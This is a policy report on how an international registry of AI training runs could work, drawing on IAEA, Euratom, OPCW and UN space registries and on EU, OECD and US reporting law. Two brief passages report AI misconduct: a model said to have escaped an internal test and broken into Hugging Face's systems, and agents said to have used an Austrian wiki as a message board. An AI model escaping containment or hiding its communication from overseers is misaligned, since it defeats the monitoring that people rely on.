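If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. A measurement of 518 kg leaves 2 kg unaccounted for. A small difference may be measurement error, but a large or growing one needs an explanation.

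Most states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more about their nuclear sites, research and manufacturing, and to update the declaration by 15 May each year. The IAEA checked over 1,300 plants and other locations in 2024. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field and used 1,400 surveillance cameras and 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also wants companies to plan for these checks early. In *Viewpoint*, Madden (2026) announced a training day on applying safeguards to new reactor designs.

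States with very little nuclear material can use a shortened agreement that suspends most reporting. Some still have an early version, which restricts the IAEA so much that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, lists 15 such states for 2024. An AI registry that excused small states from filing would have the same problem, because its staff couldn't tell a state with no large clusters from one that was hiding them.

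Iran is the best-known recent failure. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the agency linked to a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (September 2025) recalls that the case came to light because the agency detected nuclear material at places Iran had never declared. Accounts for the declared plants could hardly have revealed that material.

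In a second failure, which was obvious almost at once, Iran stopped sending required reports on its uranium stockpiles after military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. By November it had sent none for more than five months, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* on a new resolution. The IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran in July that it aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. A fixed deadline makes it easy to notice when a state stops reporting, but does little to expose a site the state never reported.

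### Euratom

In the European Union, nuclear operators report directly to the European Commission under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) has articles on declaring a plant's basic technical characteristics, later changes to them, a description of the site and a programme of activities. The Commission checks the operators' accounts, then reports to the IAEA, so it does much of what a national authority does elsewhere.

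For example, Newcleo, a company based in France, sent the Commission the design of a small reactor because the new regulation requires developers to consider safeguards at the design stage, according to the news site Abravito (*Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment*).

The previous regulation, from 2005, required operators to send inventory changes within 15 days of the end of each month. The IAEA's standard agreement gives a state 30 days. Any system in which an office collects companies' reports and passes the data on needs a similar gap between the two deadlines, or officials will have no time to correct mistakes before they report.

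The new regulation took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), but switching to the new forms will take much longer. In *Accession to the European Union treaty*, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, lists most of the old annexes as valid until October 2028. The revision followed a 2022 evaluation, which concluded that the rules had gradually become less effective (IEU Monitoring, 2025). Twenty years between revisions was too long even for nuclear energy, and it would be far too long for a registry of AI training.

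In Euratom's most famous failure, a ship left Antwerp in November 1968 with about 200 tonnes of uranium oxide for an Italian company, and the cargo never arrived. Euratom officials discovered the loss months later, when they followed up on the delivery. They had a record of the sale and could ask the buyer about it, but by then it was too late to recover the cargo. The public heard about the loss only in 1977, and according to most accounts the uranium ended up in Israel.

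### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows factories to make many of the same substances for peaceful uses. Member states therefore declare their factories' activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

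The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. A site must declare its work with other chemicals if it exceeds certain amounts in a year:

- **Schedule 2:** 1 kg of the most dangerous chemicals, 100 kg of some others and 1 tonne of the rest.
- **Schedule 3:** 30 tonnes of chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene.
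- **Other organic chemicals:** 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Companies must declare Schedule 2 chemicals from a tenth of the amount that allows the OPCW to inspect the site, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). An AI registry could use the same ratio. If governments wanted to examine runs above 10^26 FLOP, they could ask for declarations from 10^25. A company that underestimated such a run by a factor of two would still have to declare it.

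The British system shows each step. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals to provide information about certain toxic chemicals and to admit inspectors. The national authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organisations a year. They enter their figures in its secure online database, and the authority sends the national declaration through the OPCW's own secure system. There are three annual deadlines:

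| Declaration | Deadline | When Britain filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All activities in the past year | 31 March | 18 March |
| Next year's plans for Schedule 1 | 2 October | 20 August |
| Next year's plans for Schedules 2 and 3 | 1 November | 23 September |

Most of the paperwork under the Chemical Weapons Act concerns small users. In 2025, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of unscheduled organic chemicals, and only ten declared Schedule 1 or 2 activities above the thresholds. Another 253 reported smaller quantities, which the authority adds up into national totals, according to the energy department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

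The OPCW (2025) reports that 80 states had declared 5,502 facilities by the end of 2024. India alone had 680 in 2023, according to its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2024. After 108 of them, they recommended that the declaration include more information, and at three sites they found they had no right to inspect because the declaration was wrong.

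Many states also file late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 states met the March 2026 deadline. Six of them filed to say they had nothing to declare, which lets officials distinguish them from states that failed to file. A year earlier, 21 states with something to declare had missed the deadline. Ten of them filed by the end of April, and Belgium was a day late, but Kuwait took almost a year. If other states had treated each delay as evidence of a secret weapons programme, the convention would have been in constant crisis.

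Trade records are much less reliable. Exporting and importing states both declare their totals, and the OPCW compares them. For 2023, it found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold, or 70 per cent. The rate was almost the same for 2019, at 581 of 817, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane explanations for discrepancies between countries' trade declarations. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a decimal comma. A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries report it in different years. Some countries apply the threshold to each company's trade instead of the total for all companies. The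 OPCW (2017) found that differences between national rules were the most common cause. States would have similar trouble reporting an AI training run that crosses a border or continues into a new year.

Syria shows how a state can deliberately mislead the system. It joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW supervised the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But OPCW specialists found gaps and contradictions in its declaration. Syria eventually submitted 20 amendments, which added a production facility, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. Investigators also documented chemical attacks after 2013 and attributed some of them to Syrian forces.

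After President Assad lost power in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, and that only 7 of its 26 questions about Syria's declaration have been answered. More accurate filings from Syrian companies would have made little difference, since the government was hiding its own weapons. An AI registry would face the same problem with a military laboratory. The convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so.

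### Satellites

The United Nations has kept a register of objects launched into space since 1962. The main treaty governing the register, in force since 1976, requires each member to set up a national registry and send information to the UN Secretary-General. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) keeps the international register and publishes the entries.

A satellite operator usually gives the registration details to its own government when it applies for a licence. In the United States, the State Department keeps the national registry. An entry in the UN register needs only the launching state, a name or number for the object, the date and place of launch, basic details of the orbit and the object's general function. States must send this information "as soon as practicable", but there is no fixed deadline for judging whether an entry is late.

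Even with a form this short, states do not register every space object. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* puts the share registered at about 85 per cent. People discover the omissions because launches are hard to hide and UNOOSA's online index shows which objects are unregistered. In early 2026, however, the index was offline and UNOOSA was still processing 24 submissions.

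States registered a record 2,636 space objects in 2025, according to UNOOSA (2026). In a 2023 study, UNOOSA expected tens of thousands of new satellites this decade and warned that registration would also have to keep up with changes of ownership.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four satellites because it considered them too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The launch was public, so the case came to light within two months, and the company later agreed to pay $900,000. An AI company that moved a training run abroad would be much harder to catch, because there would be no public launch to reveal it.

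### Features that recur

The four systems have much the same structure but differ in how quickly companies and states must report and who can read the entries.

| System | Company files with | International recipient | Main deadlines | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | National authority | IAEA | 30 days after the month ends; 15 May for the wider declaration | Confidential |
| Euratom | European Commission | IAEA | 15 days after the month ends, under the 2005 rules | Confidential |
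| Chemical weapons | National authority | OPCW | 31 March, 2 October and 1 November | Mostly confidential |
| Space | Own government | UNOOSA | "As soon as practicable" | Public |

A treaty cannot make Merrow fill in a form unless a law makes it binding on companies. Euratom's rules apply directly to operators, but the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on national laws, which many states are slow to pass. Of the 24 states in a UN conference on the Middle East, 14 have a comprehensive law to implement the convention, five have a partial one and five have none. An AI treaty could require members to pass their laws before the first declaration is due.

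The OPCW can question one office in Britain instead of 350 organisations. That office can also correct errors before they reach the OPCW, though companies have to trust it with their secrets.

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) contains standard numbered forms for each kind of chemical activity, and states can fill them in electronically. But the trade figures show that identical forms aren't enough if countries have different rules about what to count.

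**Past and future activities.** A report on the past year can be accurate, while a declaration of plans gives inspectors time to prepare. Under the chemical convention, if a company decides on additional Schedule 2 or 3 production after the annual deadline, its state must declare that production at least five days before it begins.

**Protection of business secrets.** Under OPCW guidance, officials who email discrepancy reports should replace the other country's name with a code. The organisation's reports still do not name one of the states that declared chemical weapons, because that state asked not to be named. The OPCW also has a secure system, but only 66 states had registered users for it by the end of 2024.

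### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An inspector who finds a discrepancy at a reactor or chemical plant in March can visit the same building in May, because the company cannot move production to another country overnight. A company can move a training run much faster. Suppose Merrow's model has a trillion parameters and a saved copy of the unfinished run takes 16 bytes for each. The copy would be 16 terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 21 minutes. If Merrow had already rented chips and stored its training data abroad, it could resume there the same day. Each government might then declare only the half of the run trained in its country, and both halves might fall below the threshold.

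Inspectors can also check an operator's uranium records by weighing the material that is left. Merrow's 100-day run would use 72 million chip-hours, which inspectors could not recount afterwards. They could still compare the chip-hours a cluster can supply with those used by the jobs its owner declared, but the evidence for those jobs would be computer logs, which the owner might alter. The finished model is physical evidence of a sort, but Merrow could copy or delete it.

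The chemical convention's calendar is also too slow. A run that Merrow finished in April would not appear in an annual declaration until the following March. Plans are due up to 14 months before the activity, long before a developer would have a reliable compute figure. The five-day rule for additional production is a much better model for AI than the annual deadline.

Chemical thresholds also last much longer than FLOP thresholds, because a tonne of a given chemical is as dangerous now as it was in 1997.

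The nuclear system puts its strictest duties on states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and only on civilian plants they offer. JAEA's summary for 2024 lists a total of ten selected plants across all five. An "IAEA for AI" that copied this arrangement would collect the least information from the two countries that lead in AI. The chemical convention is a better precedent here because the same rules apply to every member and both countries file declarations.

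Registration is easier for AI in some ways. Very few companies can afford the largest runs, so a national authority might deal with a dozen developers instead of 350 organisations. Large data centres also stay in one place even if a run moves, so their operators could report chips and capacity on a fixed schedule, much as nuclear plant operators report their stocks of uranium.

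## Whether companies should report to their government or to an international body

An AI registry could rely on declarations by governments, as the chemical weapons treaty does, or on direct filing by companies, as Euratom does. A third option is dual filing, in which a company files with both its national authority and the international body. The government also sends its own declaration to the international body, which compares the two records.

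### The case for state declarations

Merrow's own government is the only authority that can easily force it to file. Officials can fine the company or demand its records, whereas an international body would have to ask the government to do so. Under a treaty, the government is also responsible for errors in the company's reports. If Merrow sent a wrong figure straight to the international body, other states could accuse its government of a violation even though no official had seen the form.

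A government can also remove sensitive details before anything leaves the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an advance that makes training ten times as efficient. If a company told an international regulator about it, competitors and hostile governments might find out.

Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator who knows a model's compute and benchmark scores can estimate how efficient its algorithms are without learning how they work. Even the FLOP total in Merrow's entry could therefore alert a rival state to a breakthrough, so Merrow's own government might want to give only a rough figure. But a government that can edit entries can also hide a run.

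### The case for direct filing

Filing directly with the international body is faster. Suppose a company must file within five days of starting a run, and its government then has ten days to check the filing and pass it on. At Merrow's rate, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so the international body might not hear about the run until 12 days after it ended. Direct filing would cut that delay to two days.

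Belfield expects multinational developers to want common reporting rules, because otherwise they might have to give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information. A common form would also make entries easier for the international body to compare.

Most importantly, if AI companies reported directly to an international body, their governments would have fewer chances to delay or suppress entries. Under existing systems that rely on governments to report, Kuwait's chemical declaration arrived almost a year late, and Iran stopped sending reports on its uranium.

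Some governments may also lack the staff to monitor companies themselves. Trager and colleagues think many smaller or poorer states could not feasibly build a capable AI regulator, so they would let an international organisation monitor companies at a state's request. They cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said people would have less confidence in a lift if its sign said the owner of the house had inspected it.

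### The case for both

If the international body holds two records of each run, one from the company and one from its government, it can see where they differ. If Merrow has filed a run that its government hasn't declared, the government is late, has made a mistake or is hiding something. Officials also know to ask Merrow about any run that the government has declared but the company didn't file.

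Too many false alarms, like those in the chemical trade records, would make these warnings useless. Dual filing should produce fewer because Merrow would supply the figures for both records, whereas exporting and importing countries count separately. Both records would still need the same form and reference number, and the government would need a few days to explain any correction.

The comparison also depends on timing. If officials could review Merrow's direct filing before it left the country, they could make sure the two records agreed. Merrow should therefore send both records on the same day.

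A state worried about secrets could accept a weaker version, in which Merrow sends the international body only a digital fingerprint of the facts that the state must declare. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document that changes if anyone alters a single character of the document. The document would also need to contain a long random number to stop anyone from guessing its contents. The body would know only that Merrow had filed something until the government made its declaration, which the body could then check against the fingerprint.

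### Three difficult cases

Suppose Merrow is a national champion, a company that its government wants to protect from foreign rivals. Under state declarations, officials could delay Merrow's registry entry or understate its FLOP count. Direct filing would help if Merrow wanted to be honest, perhaps to keep the trust of foreign customers. But Merrow might want secrecy as much as its government does, or a secrecy law might forbid it to file. Dual filing exposes a government that acts alone, but not one that agrees on a false figure with the company. More people would have to know about a lie they agreed on, though, and any of them could report it.

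A secret state project is harder to register, because if no company carries out the run, only a state can declare it. Governments may not have the information in their civilian registries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws often exempt defence and national security. Separate rules apply there, and because these are often unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a rule exists. Under dual filing, a private contractor that supplied the chips might reveal the project, but its government would probably classify the contract.

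The third case is a company with a presence in ten countries. If Merrow carried out five large runs a year and every country required its own filing, state declarations would take 50 filings a year. Dual filing would take 55, and direct filing alone would take five. If the ten countries agreed that Merrow should file only at home, state declarations would also take five filings, and dual filing would take ten. The burden comes mainly from uncoordinated national laws, so governments could remove most of it without giving up control. The EU has done this for its members by having developers of the largest models file with its AI Office instead of 27 national regulators.

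| Case | State declaration | Direct filing | Dual filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government protects a national champion | It can delay, alter or omit the entry | Works if the company is willing and free to file | Exposes a government acting alone, but not collusion |
| Government runs a secret project | Depends on the government's honesty | No company to file | A contractor might reveal it |
| Company in ten countries, five runs a year | 50 filings, or 5 if it files only at home | 5 filings | 55 filings, or 10 if it files only at home |

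Dual filing does best in the first case and is affordable in the third if countries coordinate. None of the routes solves the second.

### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues would leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries after checking that they had adopted international standards and could enforce them. Countries could then ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell advanced chips there.

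In the version they describe, a certified country would require three kinds of licence:

1. **For models** above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. The developer would describe the training method, data and hardware to its own regulator before starting.
2. **For companies** that train models above a certain amount of compute. They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
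3. **For data centres** above a size such as 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for the chips they buy and report customers who train frontier models.

If Merrow rented its chips, both Merrow and the data centre would report the run to Merrow's regulator, a kind of dual filing within one country. The international organisation would receive information about the country's regulations and could optionally track the location and ownership of AI chips, but it would not normally hold Merrow's filing. Trager and colleagues describe national agencies as a "firewall" that limits the flow of secrets to international officials.

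The certification idea resembles the audit of national rules that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Beijing a few months later. One objection to that audit is that a country could pass with an excellent law it never enforced. Trager and colleagues address this problem by borrowing from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses whether countries' measures against money laundering work in practice as well as on paper. They report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but concede that it is hard to know how much this reduced money laundering.

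The certification proposal also addresses the problem that countries often avoid punishing one another. A country could earn certification only by writing the trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law and risk losing its own certification. The arrangement could weaken if a large market left, since other countries might then drop the requirement too.

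Certification alone is a poor substitute for a registry. It shows that a country's system generally works, but not that the country has recorded a particular run. A government could apply the rules strictly to every company except Merrow and still be certified. The proposal excludes military and intelligence projects because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on those to take longer. Two of the 12 co-authors worked for Microsoft, a company that such a system would regulate, although the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

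### An agency with access to companies

Belfield's International AI Agency would also set standards and check whether countries apply them, but it could look at individual companies and clusters too. Belfield describes the difference from Trager's organisation as a matter of degree. The agency would develop in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share data and information, such as the date on which a company plans to start training.
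3. Governments agree on common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies have published with the rules and with independent findings. It also checks whether companies notified the right government about each model they released.
5. Auditors try out visits to the largest data centres.

Exchanging planned training dates at the second stage would give governments some of the benefits of a registry before a central one existed. At the fourth stage, the agency would depend mainly on national records and public documents, though it might also test remote monitoring of chips. It would need company records or access to data centres to find a run that a government had left out.

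Belfield proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. States could not avoid the restriction for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. A state that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem.

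The threat of losing chips gives a government that imports them a strong reason not to hide Merrow's filings. It matters much less to countries that control part of the supply chain, including the United States. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, so the threat would do little to make the two leading AI powers report to each other. Belfield accepts that the agreement could encourage smuggling and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent being excluded.

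### The OECD's voluntary reports

AI companies already report directly to one international body, the OECD. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code.

An organisation can file if it is based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another place that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. By late November 2026, the OECD had recorded 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from roughly 44 organisations, some of which filed in both years.

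Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic filed in both rounds. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a participation guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists Google and Amazon in the first round, but not Meta or xAI. No filer in either round was based in China. Many of the other filers are far from the frontier of AI development, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

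The framework also shows the limits of voluntary reporting. The Japanese guide says that 57 organisations had pledged to use the new version of the form when it launched in May 2026. Only 35 reports were published that year, so at least 22 of those organisations had not yet appeared on the OECD's list six months after the launch.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD publishes each report in full, so organisations have to leave out anything confidential. Reports are due every year, and the penalty for missing one or acting inconsistently with one is possible removal from the OECD's public list of participants.

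The reports contain almost nothing that a registry of training runs would need. The OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers matters such as how a company assesses risks, protects its models and labels AI-generated content, but has no questions about training compute, individual runs or clusters. The sections on risk, security and transparency in the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* have none either. Merrow could complete the form, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours, without mentioning its 30,000 chips or its 100-day run.

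Comparing companies is also difficult. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 first-round reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Anthropic (2025) answered the first two questions by referring readers to its website.

Still, the OECD framework shows that several leading developers will send the same form to an international office when the information is harmless. The OECD can also ask for supporting material that it does not publish. A registry could build on that power, but it would need a secure system for receiving sensitive data and a legal duty for companies to file. China is also not an OECD member, and a registry without Chinese companies could not support an agreement between the United States and China.

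### Confidentiality and export controls

Merrow's contracts might forbid it from revealing what it knows about a cloud provider's data centre, and its own government might classify some of the details. A national law could override the contracts, but it could not override another country's secrecy rules. Merrow would also worry about leaks. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts, so the company might have no one to sue if the registry's staff lost its data.

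In the 1990s, as Belfield recalls, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. A registry could reduce similar fears among AI companies by collecting only a few facts about each run. For more sensitive information, Trager and colleagues point to how the IAEA handles intelligence from governments. The agency has its staff sign non-disclosure agreements, limits access to a few people and punishes breaches. Some governments brief only its director general and a few chosen staff.

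Export controls can apply to technical information as well as goods. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even within the United States. An international body would employ people from many countries, so a company could need an export licence to send it a detailed filing.

The developer's name, the dates and the total FLOP are unlikely to raise export-control problems. The risk is higher for details of how Merrow connects its chips or trains its model, and higher still for code. The stricter draft treaties would therefore be much more likely to conflict with export controls than a simple registry would. Governments could exempt a fixed list of facts before the first filing is due. Without an exemption, the company would have to wait for a licence, and direct filing would no longer be faster.

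### Competition law

Competition law forbids rival companies to make certain agreements that harm their customers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

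Much of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

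The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. A law requiring each company to report its runs separately would be much easier to defend, particularly because Merrow could file its report and then train as fast as it liked.

A registry could still reduce competition. Companies could use advance notice of a competitor's run to estimate roughly when a new model might arrive and how much is being invested in it. If Merrow and its rivals could read one another's plans, each might slow down once it saw that nobody else was ahead, and customers would wait longer for better models. The registry should therefore keep planned runs secret from other companies and publish only totals or old entries. Companies would take a greater legal risk if they set up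 such an information exchange themselves.

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. A waiver limited to conversations might not cover a regular exchange of data about training runs, so a reporting law would need its own protection for companies that file. President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Unless that changes, American companies filing directly with an international body would have to do so voluntarily and rely on their lawyers' judgement about the risk.

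## What companies must already report under national and EU law

Developers of the largest AI models already have to report to public authorities in the European Union, China, South Korea and California. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model or when something goes wrong. In the EU, however, a company may have to notify the European Commission of a model it is still training. In 2024, the United States proposed a fuller system for reporting training runs but abandoned it.

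The laws are easier to compare if Merrow sells its models worldwide and earns more than $500 million a year.

### The EU's two-week notice

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission when the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office handles the notices.

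According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the notice is due "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Merrow's run would pass 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day, but the company would know well before then that it would. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start a large pre-training run. If Merrow committed its chips three weeks before training began, its notice would be due a week before the start. If it settled the plan only the day before, it could file as late as the thirteenth day of training, after the run had crossed the threshold.

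The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so an estimate of compute would probably be enough. Article 52 does not require the dates of the run, the location of the chips or the name of a cloud provider, which another government would need to match an entry to a data centre. Providers must also keep technical documentation on the training process, compute and energy use, but they give it to the AI Office only on request.

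The rules are less clear for models that a company never sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary, considers this a structural gap and cites an OpenAI model that escaped from an internal test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The gap is narrower for notification than for other duties, because the Commission wants companies to notify it during training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that a notice may be due before the model is on the market. But the Commission also describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so if Merrow wanted a model only for its own research, it could argue that it had nothing to report.

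That argument would fail if Merrow's internal use counted as placing the model on the market. The Commission says internal use counts when the model is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that answers European customers' emails would count. It is much harder to say whether a model that helps Merrow's engineers design its successor would, and this is the kind of use that worries people most about unreleased models.

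### What the EU counts as one model

The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Merrow would therefore have to file only one notice for its chat, coding and banking models. The EU's "model" is close to what other proposals call a training run.

However, the rule lets a company improve a model greatly through later training without having to submit a new notice. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission accepts that this transitional period can cover a version released today if it comes from an older training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a new product is covered, because companies rarely say which run it comes from.

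A provider may choose how to estimate its compute. If it uses another model to generate training data that isn't public, it must include the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train that model.

Another company that modifies Merrow's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, or about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Merrow keeps that total secret and the other company cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is roughly a tenth as high.

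If its model passed 10^25 FLOP, Merrow could submit evidence with its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the extra safety duties would apply until the Commission agreed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. It can do the same for a model it discovers without having received a notice. These powers let the EU regulate capable models that use little compute, but officials have to find those models first.

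### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office used that year to collect information and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The page does not give the number of notices.

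Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that these fines also cover false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A provider can therefore be fined for an inaccurate filing even if its model causes no harm.

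The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Zhang lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies with no informal contact with the office, and that the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. If Cornelißen is right, the office used its new power mainly to learn about companies it did not already know, which would be sensible because it relies on companies to come forward and notify it.

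Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", which, like the rule for registering satellites, sets no specific deadline. In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before publicly confirming it.

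The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The Omnibus did not change the notification duty in Article 52, where the Commission's official text marks no amended passages. The larger changes concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The rules for these systems now take effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

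### The missing list and the rules on sharing

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first edition, and the Commission did not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI content, but no list of models.

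Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, found 39 of these summaries. The researchers thought another 20 models should have had one but couldn't be certain. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if both come from the same base model. Google had covered whole families of models in single documents. Of the Chinese developers, only MiniMax had published anything. An official list of models and their versions would let outsiders check for gaps without guessing.

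The notices are confidential, but Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share them, where necessary, with regulators in other countries with which they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. An American or Chinese regulator could in principle receive Merrow's notice this way. The provision covers "regulatory authorities of third countries", and it is doubtful whether an international registry would count as one.

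### The American system that never took effect

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop models above a training threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Anyone acquiring a very large compute cluster had to report its location and total computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel such reports.

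In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have worked in stages:

1. A company would notify the bureau about two weeks after the end of each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about the run or cluster, the company's security and its test results.
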